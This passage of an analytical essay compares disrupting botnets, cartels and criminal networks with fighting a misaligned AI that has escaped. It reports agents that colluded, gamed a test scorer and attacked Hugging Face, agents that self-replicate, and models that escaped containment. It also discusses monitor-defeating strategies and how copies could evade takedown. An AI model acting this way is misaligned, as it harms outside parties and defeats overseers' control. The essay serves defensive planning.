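Defenders can also misjudge how much time they will gain when an adversary is near its ceiling. An adversary at 95 per cent of its ceiling has almost stopped growing, and at its current pace would need 600 days to double. If a strike removes half its capacity, it recovers in about 132 days, rather than the 600 a defender might expect, because the strike makes room for growth. This is one reason a market that has looked stable for years can refill quickly.

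The model also assumes that every strike removes a share of the network, whereas defenders often have the resources to remove a fixed number of servers. If they can disable 50, they remove half of a network of 100 and gain 30 days. Against a network of 1,000, the same effort removes 5 per cent and gains about two days. *Growth and Containment of a Hierarchical Criminal Network* (2015) simulated police pursuing a growing criminal organisation and found a similar pattern. The faster the organisation recruited, the less likely the police were to eradicate it, and they caught the leader early or not at all.

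An adversary can also learn to protect itself. Suppose defenders strike the original adversary once a month, removing 50 per cent of it the first time, then 40, 30 and 20 as it learns. Starting from a size of 100, it is at about 134 after the fourth strike, on day 90. Although the adversary has grown and each strike achieves less, the campaign has not backfired, because without the strikes the adversary would have reached 800. Strikes that keep losing their effect do eventually stop being worth the effort.

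In the model, four strikes that each remove half gain about as much time as a single strike that removes 94 per cent. The choice between them matters because of learning. Defenders should prefer a single strike that removes as much as possible if the adversary learns more from each strike than they do, and a series if they learn more. According to the University of Amsterdam, the researchers behind the Dutch model of criminal networks recommend ongoing, adaptive intervention that monitors how the network changes. That suits a police force with informants inside the network better than it suits defenders with one secret technique that the adversary can block as soon as it has seen it.

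### The same arithmetic for Mexico's cartels

In *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico*, Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope (2023) fitted a model of cartel growth to national figures for murders, missing people and arrests. They assumed what fraction of these people were cartel members and worked out how many people the cartels must have recruited to keep growing. In their model, 150 cartels gain members by recruiting and lose them to arrests, fights with each other, and the dropouts and internal instability that come with size.

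The cartels grew from an estimated 115,000 members in 2012 to 175,000 in 2022, despite nearly 6,000 arrests a year. In 2021 they recruited an estimated 19,300 people, lost 6,500 in conflict and 5,700 to arrest, and ended the year with about 7,000 more members. At that pace, membership doubles roughly every 17 years, far more slowly than a botnet grows.

On current trends, the model projects that by 2027 the cartels would have 26 per cent more members than in 2022, and weekly deaths would be 40 per cent higher. If the government doubled arrests, membership would still rise by 6 per cent and deaths by 8 per cent. If recruitment fell by half, membership would fall by 11 per cent and deaths by 25 per cent.

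In the model, doubling arrests would result in about 35,000 fewer cartel members and almost a quarter fewer deaths than doing nothing extra, which supports more arrests. The "rise in homicides and cartel members" that the abstract links to more arrests is a rise only compared with 2022.

The comparison between the two policies is also uneven, because at 2021 levels doubling arrests removes another 5,700 people a year from the cartels, while halving recruitment keeps about 9,650 from joining. The researchers do not show that the two would be equally difficult or expensive.

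Rojas (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law*, objects that a government could do both, and that the model by Prieto-Curiel and colleagues rests on guesses. They assumed that cartel members make up 10 per cent of violent deaths and missing people and 5 per cent of those imprisoned. When they varied the resulting numbers by about a fifth in each direction, they still got between 160,000 and 185,000 members. Rojas thinks this test is far too narrow for a model that also requires 22,350 values for how fiercely each cartel fights every other.

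His more important objection is that data on losses cannot determine both the size of the cartels and the rate at which they recruit. A thousand recruits a year could be 1 per cent of 100,000 members or 2 per cent of 50,000. The data therefore cannot rule out that cartels respond to more arrests by recruiting faster. A lasting increase in the recruitment rate could make arrests backfire, but Prieto-Curiel and colleagues hold the rate fixed in their model. The model also omits fights over who succeeds an arrested leader, which the studies of Mexican leader removals suggest are an important source of violence, so its results apply best to arrests of ordinary members.

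### Attacks on a simulated cannabis network

In *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption* (2014), Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot studied how a criminal network repairs itself. They combined Dutch police intelligence from January 2008 to January 2012, some of it from informants, with arrest records from the same region. They used these to reconstruct a network active in several criminal markets, then kept only the people involved in growing cannabis. Public Safety Canada summarises the study in *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016).

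Growing cannabis on a large scale takes a chain of roles. Some are common and easy to refill, but three looked like weak points: coordinators, owners of "growshops", and specialists such as people who tamper with the electricity supply.

The study tested five ways of choosing whom to remove from the network. Two targeted the people in the most influential positions, two targeted those with the most valuable skills or roles, and one picked people at random. The study combined these with three rules for how the remaining members repair the network.

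None of the five strategies worked. In some runs the network became more efficient than before the attack. The proposed explanation is that it had been inefficient because nothing had forced it to improve, and losing members made it reorganise. Windle and Farrell's argument about second-best methods does not cover this case, because the criminals had never looked for their best option.

A network that lost a third of its growers could become more efficient and still produce less cannabis. The result also depends on the three repair rules, which are assumptions about how criminals find replacements. The result is good evidence that a network with plenty of potential replacements can survive the loss of its key people, but weaker evidence that police raids increase the supply of cannabis.

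Duijn and colleagues still see a case for disruption, but they think it requires "a long-term consistent intervening effort". They found that attacks worked better on recently formed networks than on older ones. They also expect repeated disruption to make a network more visible over time, giving the police new chances to watch it and identify who is next in line for the central roles.

Van Elteren and colleagues found nearly the reverse in some of their simulations, where the network became harder to see under pressure. Their simulated criminals can drop contacts as well as make them, and a network with fewer links is harder to trace. Which model is more accurate probably depends on whether the criminals can work alone. If they can, they can go quiet, but if they need an electrician, they have to risk exposure by contacting one.

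The most effective targets also differed between the two models. Van Elteren and colleagues found that arresting the people who connect different parts of the network was among the most effective ways of reducing crime, though the effect faded. In the other model, recruiting informants worked best when the police chose them at random. Both results suggest that the right target depends on what the network does next, which a chart of its current members does not show.

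### When partial action does harm

The risk of harm is greatest when survivors can fight over what the target leaves behind. Removing the leader of a Mexican cartel left ports and border crossings for others to seize by force. Closing an exchange or a botnet leaves customers for others to compete for, but the competitors rarely use violence against each other.

A second danger is forcing the adversary to make an investment that it will keep, such as Russia's tankers. Paying more for each shipment gives the adversary no such lasting benefit. Defenders who expect such an investment have reason to wait until they can also block the alternative, or to act sooner only if the immediate damage is worth the loss of leverage.

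A close partner left intact can also undo a thorough operation, as TrickBot's operators did when they helped bring back Emotet. If a strong rival is left intact, the operation can end up benefiting that rival. In both cases, the share of the target removed is a poor predictor of the result, because much depends on groups outside the target.

### When partial action helps

Partial action does the most good when it takes away something scarce. In 2017 PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, and according to Vu and colleagues the booters' revenue dropped significantly. The booters then switched to cryptocurrency, so convenient payment was scarce only for a while. Domain names were hardly scarce. The removal share is therefore best measured on whatever takes longest to replace. This helps explain why the operation against TrickBot gained weeks rather than the 122 days in the example.

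Slow regrowth helps for the same reason. The operators of GameOver Zeus needed hundreds of thousands of new victims to restore the botnet to its former size, and they could infect only a limited number of computers a day. A defender who cannot remove much can sometimes slow the regrowth instead. Britain's search adverts against booters did not remove any of them, but the adverts seem to have discouraged new customers for about as long as they ran.

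Damage to trust can outlast damage to equipment when the adversary depends on strangers dealing with each other. The booters that returned after the 2022 seizures regained only 10 to 20 per cent of their visitors. False signals also worked well in the small attacks that Duxbury and Haynie simulated on a dark-web market. Attacking trust will not work against an adversary whose members know each other well or do not need to trust anyone.

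Finally, even a short delay is useful if it comes at the right time or if defenders use it to clean infected devices. Vu and colleagues think that repeated seizures can make booters hard to run at scale during school holidays and at Christmas, when attacks usually peak, and Microsoft disrupted TrickBot just before an election. The police who seized Emotet's servers used them to distribute a program that later removed the malware, leaving the operators little to reclaim. By contrast, many of the routers infected by another botnet, VPNFilter, were still compromised two years after its disruption.

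## How a misaligned AI with distributed assets would resemble these adversaries, and how it would not

A modern AI model is a large file of numbers (its weights) together with the software that runs it. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can start a copy, and thousands of copies can run at once. That makes an AI more like a botnet than a cartel. But unlike a botnet, which does nothing new until a person sends it instructions, an AI agent (a model set up to take actions, such as running commands or sending messages) can choose its own next step.

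### What such an AI might hold

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, lists four things an AI would have to do to replicate on its own: obtain its weights, get them running on new computers, acquire money or computing power for further copies, and keep hold of those computers without coming back under human control.

An AI that managed all four might hold five kinds of asset. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the earlier cases, since nobody has fought such an AI.

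| Asset | What the AI would use it for | Closest earlier case | How easily it could replace a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Running at all | Russia's tankers | Slowly, if it needs many powerful chips |
| Copies of its weights | Restarting after a loss | The exchange that Garantex's operators had ready | In minutes or hours, as long as one copy survives |
| Money | Renting computers and paying people | Garantex's reserves | Depends on what it can earn or steal |
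| Online accounts | Renting, buying and communicating | Booters' domain names | Probably within hours |
| Human helpers | Physical work, and anything that requires a legal identity | Central America's haulage gangs | Quickly, if it can pay |

Computing power is the AI's most important asset, because it can't use the others unless it's running. An AI able to run a hacking campaign for months would probably need tens to hundreds of top-end AI chips. It would have to keep paying for them or breaking into other people's. An early version might fail to cover its costs and stop running even if no one attacked it.

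### How close this is

Palisade Research, an American research group, tested whether AI agents could break into a computer over a network and start a working copy of a model there. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that within 12 months the success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent for the best models from the AI company Anthropic, and from 0 to 33 per cent for models from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

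The group also told Qwen, a model whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba publishes, to copy itself. A small version running on a single high-end chip succeeded in 33 per cent of attempts. Min reports in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that in one run it spread across computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction. The researchers stopped it after three stages.

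Differences in success rates matter because they compound. Suppose every copy attacks one new computer an hour and each success adds a copy. At a success rate of 6 per cent, one copy becomes four in a day. At 33 per cent it becomes about 940, and at 81 per cent about 1.5 million. Real growth would stop far sooner, because the copies would run out of badly defended computers with suitable chips.

The experiment was also easier than a real attack. The researchers told the agents to replicate, gave them tools and pointed them at computers with planted flaws. The Claude and GPT agents installed Qwen's weights instead of their own, which their developers keep secret. The Decoder also points out that the experiment measured whether agents can replicate, not whether they are inclined to.

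Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that the agents had performed fairly standard intrusion tasks. He thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos cannot feasibly replicate itself at present because it needs too many resources, and he worries more about criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI at a Swiss business school, calls the system "a worm with a planner attached" but considers the rate of improvement new.

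In February and March 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that these models could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" but could not make it very robust. A rogue deployment is a group of agents that keep working by themselves without any human's knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept it going once the company made shutting it down a high priority.

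David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks at Anthropic playing a hostile model and estimated that the company would catch a real one within days or, at most, weeks (80,000 Hours, *Landmark new METR report*, 2026). The same account describes a test in which an Anthropic model had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It earned nothing in any of four runs.

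These findings are limited because the companies could withdraw from the exercise without explanation and remove information about themselves. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. The findings are now nine months old. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and the companies have since built stronger models.

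In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents acted without permission during a very difficult cybersecurity test. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on the test, each supposed to work alone. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, roughly 1,200 of them contacted each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

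The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research. The two groups concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting their answers.

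The attack fits METR's spring finding that agents could not withstand an active investigation. Hundreds of agents attacked another company for days, which is alarming, but OpenAI didn't notice because nobody had been looking. It traced the attack to its own agents a day after one of its monitoring tools raised an alert.

In August the AI Security Institute reported another case, in which agents it was testing had carried out sustained and potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations. Fortune (2026) reports that agents running on Mythos had created fake profiles and attacked service providers.

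Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to 12 months, according to ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). In October his company warned that self-replicating AI would arrive soon. Bonifacic (2026) covers that warning in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?* but considers the threat less novel than it seems.

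### Breaking out is not the same as escaping

An AI breaks out when it acts beyond the limits its developers set, for example by reaching the internet from a closed test. It escapes fully when it runs on computers its developers do not control and can stay there despite efforts to remove it. This comparison covers only an AI that has fully escaped.

The July incident was a break-out. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems, but the published accounts do not describe copies of OpenAI's models running on anyone else's computers. Live Science mentions another break-out, in which an experimental agent built by researchers linked to Alibaba mined cryptocurrency without permission. Palisade's copies ran on other computers, but the researchers had chosen those computers and could end the experiment at any time.

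Nobody has publicly reported a full escape, and METR said in its progress report that it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. This is only partly reassuring, because a successful escape might go unnoticed for some time. OpenAI took about a week to discover what 700 of its own agents had done.

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, told the Associated Press that after breaking out, an AI might escape to an outside company's hardware, where its developer could no longer switch it off. The AI could pay for the hardware or use a customer's account without the customer's knowledge.

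Some experts think talk of rogue AI is misleading. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the same reporter that the agents in July had done "exactly what they were trained to do" and that OpenAI's security had been extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the attack a case of negligence.

Both may be right about the cause, but the agents were misaligned either way, because OpenAI did not intend them to attack another company. Hugging Face had to deal with the same intruders whether they were scheming or merely overzealous. The charge of negligence matters more for prevention, because if it is true, ordinary good security would have stopped the attack. That is less reassuring if many companies run such agents and some are careless.

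### What it would have in common with them

An AI with copies in ten countries could survive the loss of nine, much as the Jalisco cartel survived the loss of its leader. It would be more resilient than any of the botnets in one respect, because each full copy would operate itself. Defenders contained Conficker by cutting the infected machines off from its author, and they would have no such link to cut with an AI.

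This applies only to computers powerful enough to run the whole model. The AI might also control many ordinary computers and routers, which would need instructions from the few machines that could run it. Defenders could block those instructions, as they did with Conficker.

The AI could also move much of what it held. Casanova-Mazet says that the weights file in Palisade's experiment was about 119 gigabytes, which takes about 16 minutes to send over a one-gigabit connection. Cryptocurrency would move even faster, as Garantex's did on the day of the seizure. But the AI's money would have the same weak points as Garantex's. Tether could freeze any of its tokens that the AI held, and if the AI needed dollars to pay a cloud company, it would have to keep dealing with businesses that could turn it away.

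Like the botnet operators, an AI could learn from each attack on it, and the lesson could spread quickly. In July one agent found a way to get data from Hugging Face, and Forlini reports that hundreds of others were using the same method within hours. Criminals rarely share a discovery that fast, partly because they don't trust each other.

It is less clear how well a misaligned AI would learn from partial action against it. METR gave Anthropic's best internal models 32 strategies for defeating the company's monitoring, half of which worked. The models did little better than chance at identifying the ones that worked, according to 80,000 Hours. METR also found that agents improve fastest when they can make many attempts and get clear feedback on each, and that they often make poor decisions when they can't.

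The survivors of a single raid learn little from it, because they can see what they lost but not how the defenders found it. An AI could learn much more from a long series of small raids, which matters for deciding when to act.

### What would make it harder to fight

Speed is the most obvious difference. In the simple model of regrowth, removing 94 per cent of an adversary gained the defenders 122 days when its capacity doubled every 30 days. If capacity doubles every day, they gain only four days. OpenAI took longer than that to notice the July attack, and the Conficker Working Group had nearly three weeks but could not persuade every registry to cooperate.

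Copying would also let an AI replace losses much more easily than a cartel can. Mexico's cartels find plenty of recruits, but a new recruit lacks a captured boss's contacts and experience. A new copy of an AI would have all the abilities of the old one and could also have its notes. Axios reports that in July the agent that had brought the group together handed its work to a successor when its computing budget was running low. The kingpin strategy relies on some members being hard to replace, which might not be true of any member of a group of AI copies.

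One of the six mechanisms of backfire, the survival of the hardest members, would work differently for copies of the same AI model. The copies start with the same abilities, so those left after a raid would be the hardest to find but no more skilled than the rest.

Defenders would also struggle to confirm that they had removed the threat. A copy of the weights on a forgotten disk does nothing, but a person or another AI could run it years later. If the developer has published the weights, as Alibaba has with Qwen, nobody can delete every copy. Defenders could then target only the computers running the hostile version and the notes, money and accounts it had built up.

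A third problem is that copies of an AI may share goals, which may make them less likely to inform on each other or split into factions. Police depend on informants, and criminal groups often split over money or succession. In July, only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents considered telling OpenAI what was happening, and none did. Some took on experiments that would ruin their own chances in the test so that others could benefit. *Models Don't Go Rogue*, a sceptical essay from Cybernetic Forests, notes that about 95 per cent of the agents came from a single internal model.

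That is some evidence that copies of a model cooperate easily, but the agents were also working on the same test, so helping the group often served each agent's own task. They also disagreed at times. One blocked another's plan to email a real person. Another would not delete or reboot Hugging Face's systems because of the "huge ethical risks", although it kept using its access. Copies that spent months apart, with different experiences and tasks, might have much less in common. Their goals might also drift in ways that made them less dangerous.

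Copies of a misaligned AI that shared the same goals would have no reason to fight each other over a lost data centre, which would be one advantage for the defenders. In Mexico, by contrast, removing cartel leaders led to more murders because successors and rivals fought over what the leaders had controlled. Other AIs or criminal groups might still compete for the data centre, as several botnets competed for the devices that Kimwolf had infected.

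Finally, fear of arrest may have driven off Conficker's author and some booter operators, but an AI cannot be arrested, and shutting down one copy need not deter the others. Legal pressure could still work on the people and companies it deals with, such as a helper who installs its hardware, an exchange that handles its money or a firm that rents it computers. That is useful only if they know, or can find out, whom they are dealing with.

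### What would make it easier to fight

An AI's dependence on powerful chips is its greatest weakness. A booter needs only a cheap domain name and a few servers, and the botnets of March 2026 consisted mostly of household devices such as routers, none of which could run a leading AI model. The sceptics also have a strong point about size. WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in 2017, was less than 4 megabytes, while the file in Palisade's experiment was about 30,000 times larger. Sending hundreds of gigabytes across a company's network would probably look suspicious to anyone monitoring it.

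Large numbers of chips need a building, a great deal of electricity and somebody to pay the bills, so they are more like Russia's tankers than TrickBot's cheap servers. If an AI needs 200 top-end chips and defenders can find and disconnect 150 of them, they remove 75 per cent of the asset that takes longest to replace, whereas seizing 150 of its online accounts might achieve almost nothing.

This weakness may shrink. Models that run on a single gaming card have tended to match the best models of six to 12 months earlier. An AI that needs a data centre today might therefore have an equally capable successor that runs on a home computer in a year, and there are far more home computers than data centres. But the defenders would by then have stronger AI of their own, so the threat from any fixed level of ability might not grow as fast as the number of computers that could run it.

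A shortage of chips also limits growth. If most owners of powerful computers protect them well, an escaped AI might survive only as a small and fairly stable population, taking over neglected systems occasionally while defenders clear others. Cybercrime is in roughly that position now. Such a population would be a poor outcome, but very different from one that keeps doubling.

The AI could try to get round this by building parallel infrastructure, but it would need a data centre beyond the reach of the countries hunting it, perhaps protected by corrupt officials or a hostile government. Russia had a state budget to assemble its fleet, and A7 had a bank, whereas an AI would have to find the money and persuade its hosts that it would not turn on them. Other governments might attack the site or try to seize the AI for themselves. Such protection seems unlikely for an early escape, though a government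 that already earns money from cybercrime might take the risk.

Its other major weakness is that identical copies share their flaws. The police who seized Emotet's servers could send one removal program to every infected machine they reached, because all of them were running the same software. WannaCry and Mozi, another piece of malware, each contained a switch that could disable it. Similarly, an input that makes one copy of an AI stop working or reveal its location would probably affect many others.

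The developer would also have the original model and could test a method on it thousands of times before acting. Police could not test a raid on El Mencho this way. The copies outside the developer's control would have different memories and perhaps modified software, so a method that worked in the laboratory might fail on some of them. Those copies could then find out what had happened and warn others, so a shared flaw would be most useful to defenders the first time they used it.

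An escaped AI might not consist of identical copies, however. In Palisade's experiment, Claude and GPT agents set up working copies of Qwen, a different company's model. An AI that could not obtain its own weights might do the same and rely on several models with different flaws. It would lose some of the advantages of copying itself, since the other models might be less capable and might not share its goals. But a method designed to disable one model could leave the others running.

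## When to act against such an AI

Suppose a cloud company finds 40 machines running an AI that has escaped from its developer, and investigators think another 60 are running it elsewhere. Switching off the 40 today would stop whatever they are doing, but the copies on the other 60 would learn that somebody is looking for them, and perhaps how. If the investigators keep quiet and keep searching, they may find most of the rest, but the AI will have spread to more machines by then.

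### The case for acting at once

The argument for an immediate strike consists of four claims: that an AI that has just escaped depends on a few machines that defenders can identify, that it becomes harder to remove as it spreads, that defenders will notice the escape early enough, and that they will be able to switch the machines off.

In support of the first claim, Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a capable AI operates independently but has not yet set up backups. Such a window is plausible for an AI that needs many top-end chips, since few places have them, but less so if the AI prepared a hiding place before it broke out, as Garantex's operators prepared a second exchange.

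The claim about spreading is the strongest of the four. Once copies are running on many people's machines, all the owners have to act at nearly the same time.

Recent experience suggests that defenders may not notice an escaped AI. In spring 2026 a group of OpenAI's models began cheating together on cybersecurity tests and swapping ideas on a secret message board. Staff did not notice for weeks, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). If a company can miss this in its own tests, the owner of a hacked computer could easily miss an escaped AI.

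Switching the machines off may not be simple either. On 20 September another of OpenAI's models escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in its internet filtering. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) reports that the shutdown mechanism failed.

Defenders do not have to understand an AI before they act, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, but notes that these steps can overlap. An automatic limit can cut off a suspicious system before anyone knows what is wrong with it. Waiting also allows damage that a later strike cannot undo, even if it stops the source.

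Defenders therefore have a good case for acting at once if they discover the escape within hours or days. But they may not know how long the AI has been out. If it escaped two months before they found it, the early window has probably closed, and an immediate strike will be an ordinary partial intervention.

### The case for preparing first

Standard advice on computer intrusions favours patience. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), a joint advisory with agencies in Australia, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, lists blocking an intruder's servers too early as a common mistake. Servers are cheap, so the intruder moves to another one and the defenders lose sight of the intruder. Resetting a stolen password too early often fails because the intruder has others. An intruder who realises the defenders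 are watching may also hide or do more damage, for instance by setting off ransomware.

To apply this advice to an escaped AI, defenders have to believe that an early strike would miss a lot, that they can learn more without alerting the AI, that they will learn faster than it grows, and that it will do little harm in the meantime.

The advisory covers an intruder inside one organisation's network, where the defenders own all the machines and can search them. An escaped AI would be on other people's machines. Searching can also alert the adversary, and the advisory warns that even pinging an intruder's server may do so. The advisory's point about cheap servers does not apply to the top-end chips an AI uses.

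Whether to wait before acting depends heavily on the harm done during the wait. From late July 2022 the FBI was secretly inside the network of Hive, a ransomware group that had attacked more than 1,500 victims. Before announcing the operation in January 2023, the FBI gave victims decryption keys, which saved them from paying $130 million in ransoms, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2023). Waiting reduced the harm in this case. It also gave the FBI information, as it had given the Dutch police when they secretly ran the drug market Hansa.

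The other operation went badly. In summer 2021, hackers attacked between 800 and 1,500 businesses through a Florida software company. The FBI reportedly obtained a key that could have unlocked the victims' files but withheld it for nearly three weeks to avoid tipping off the hackers before a planned strike. The hackers disappeared before the FBI could act. The House Oversight Committee (2021) wrote to the FBI that the delay might have cost victims, including schools and hospitals, millions of dollars.

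Defenders therefore do better to prepare first when the AI's network grows slowly, they can map it quickly, and they can quietly prevent any serious harm already under way. Only some of these conditions held in the Garantex case. The long delay before the seizure gave investigators the customer database, but it also gave the operators time to set up a successor.

Defenders can improve their odds by slowing the AI's growth while they search. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests checking identities more strictly at cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms, and looking widely for security flaws before an AI can exploit them. These measures need not reveal which machines the defenders have found. The paper also suggests a publicity campaign urging people not to cooperate with the AI, but this would alert the AI immediately.

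### Finding the best week

In a hypothetical example, the AI is running on 100 machines when the defenders discover it, and they know where 40 of them are. They find the easy ones first, so the share they know about rises quickly and then levels off. A strike disconnects exactly the machines they know about, and it stops the AI if fewer than 50 remain.

The table shows how many machines would survive a strike in each week, depending on how fast the network grows.

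| Week of strike | Share known | Left if it doubles every four weeks | Left if it doubles every two weeks | Left if it doubles every week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 64% | 43 | 51 | 72 |
| 2 | 78% | 31 | 44 | 88 |
| 3 | 84% | 27 | 45 | 128 |
| 4 | 88% | 24 | 48 | 192 |
| 5 | 89% | 26 | 62 | 352 |
| 6 | 90% | 28 | 80 | 640 |

At the slowest growth rate, a strike in week 4 leaves the fewest machines, but any strike in the table from week 1 onwards stops the AI. If the AI is doing harm, the defenders should therefore act in week 1. When the network doubles every two weeks, week 2 is best, and a strike before week 2 or after week 4 fails. When it doubles every week, an immediate strike is best, but 60 machines still survive.

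Waiting another week reduces the number of survivors only if the unknown share shrinks by a larger factor than the network grows. Between weeks 0 and 1, the unknown share falls from 60 to 36 per cent, a factor of 0.6. A network that doubles every four weeks grows by a factor of 1.19 a week, so the number of survivors falls by 29 per cent (1.19 × 0.6 ≈ 0.71). If the network doubles every week, the defenders would have to halve the unknown share every week just to keep the number of survivors constant.

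In the fastest case, what the defenders know on the first day matters most. If they had known of 55 of the 100 machines instead of 40, an immediate strike would have left 45 and stopped the AI. Work done before any escape, such as keeping a list of who owns large clusters of AI chips, could therefore help more than several weeks of searching afterwards.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the AI fails below 50 machines. Without such a minimum, the simple model of regrowth applies, and the length of the setback depends on the share of machines removed. A network that doubles every week and loses 40 machines in week 0 has 480 by week 3. If the defenders instead wait and strike in week 3, it has 128 left. Waiting is then better even though the network grows fast, unless the AI does too much harm in those three weeks or becomes too big for the defenders to clean up.

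The defenders would also have to estimate what share of the network they know, because they cannot count machines they have not found. One way is to have two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 50 machines, the other finds 40, and 20 are on both lists. The first team has found half of the second team's machines, so it has probably found about half of the whole network, which would make the total about 100. If some machines are hard for both teams to find, this estimate of the total will be too low, and the defenders will overestimate the share they know. In the slow case, if they strike in week 4 believing that they know 88 per cent of the network but actually know 70 per cent, they will leave 60 machines running instead of 24.

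### Methods that work only once

Defenders may have a secret method against the AI, such as an input that makes every copy stop working, but using it may teach the AI how to block it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) studies this problem for a country that has found a flaw in a rival's computers.

In their model, the stakes vary from year to year like the roll of a die, from 1 to 6. The country uses its method whenever the stakes reach a threshold that it has chosen in advance. Persistence, P, is the chance that the method will still work next year if the country does not use it now. Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work if the country does. A gain next year counts for a fraction w of the same gain today. If p is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold and G is the average gain when they do, the method is worth

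pG / [(1 − wP) + pw(P − S)].

Suppose w is 0.9, an unused method never stops working, and each use has a 50 per cent chance of spoiling it. Using the method at every opportunity is then worth 6.36, while saving it for a roll of 4 or more is worth 7.69. But if a method has only a 10 per cent chance of lasting the year when unused and a 5 per cent chance when used, using it at every opportunity is best, and is worth 3.66 compared with 2.68 for saving it. Saving a method is better when it would survive if left alone but probably not if used. It is also better when a few rare events matter far more than the rest.

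If all copies of an AI share a flaw, using it would probably reveal it, which favours saving it for a strike that reaches nearly all the copies. But if the AI often rewrites its own software, the flaw may soon disappear even if unused, which favours using it early.

The model is less useful for choosing a date because its stakes in one year have no effect on those in the next. An AI that grows this week, however, is more dangerous and harder to remove next week. Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that stakes that depend on earlier events would be worth considering over very short periods.

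### When nobody knows who is responsible

Defenders may see an attack before they know that an AI is behind it. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face reported its intruders to the local police in July 2026, before it knew that they were OpenAI's models.

The research organisation RAND explored a much larger attack in an exercise called "Robot Insurgency". *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs with a total of 50 participants, including current and former US officials. The participants played senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the president. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who had launched it. In the second round, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled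 AI agents were responsible, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

The participants wanted sharply different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly act to forestall China while also seeking its help. If terrorists were responsible, participants thought the United States might need a broad coalition, preferably including China.

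They also looked for "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Not knowing who is responsible is therefore a good reason to delay military retaliation, but not to leave a compromised data centre connected.

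The exercise is evidence of what officials and analysts might want to do, not of what would work. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second round, but in the designers' scenario the AI had already spread everywhere. The designers also told participants after a week who was responsible, while real investigators might need longer or get it wrong. Participants said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action, which is dangerous if they have blamed the wrong country.

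### False alarms and warning levels

The more a response costs relative to the damage it would prevent, the surer defenders need to be that the alarm is real. If disconnecting a data centre for a day costs $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage, it is worth doing when there is more than a 1 per cent chance. A national network shutdown that costs $20 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage would need more than a 20 per cent chance.

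Gruetzemacher divides responses into three classes along similar lines. Class 0 covers closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, up to a single data centre. Class 1 includes shutting down groups of data centres and parts of the internet. Class 2 means shutting down essential infrastructure such as electricity, and requires very high confidence that the threat is real.

For accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to each other too quickly for people to intervene, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading when prices plunge. They are quick to reset, so a false alarm does limited damage. Against a hostile AI, people should authorise each step and keep it in place until they have confirmed that the threat is gone. This is a problem for the most drastic responses, because the AI that most needs one may also leave people the least time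 to become certain.

Governments could save time by agreeing in advance what counts as a warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes tracking seven kinds of behaviour: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift away from intended behaviour. It then defines six levels:

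- Level 0: nobody has observed any of these behaviours.
- Level 1: they appear only in research or controlled tests.
- Level 2: isolated incidents occur in real use, or several research findings point to the same behaviour.
- Level 3: several incidents in real use follow a consistent pattern.
- Level 4: incidents are widespread, three or more of the behaviours occur in one case, and there is evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm.
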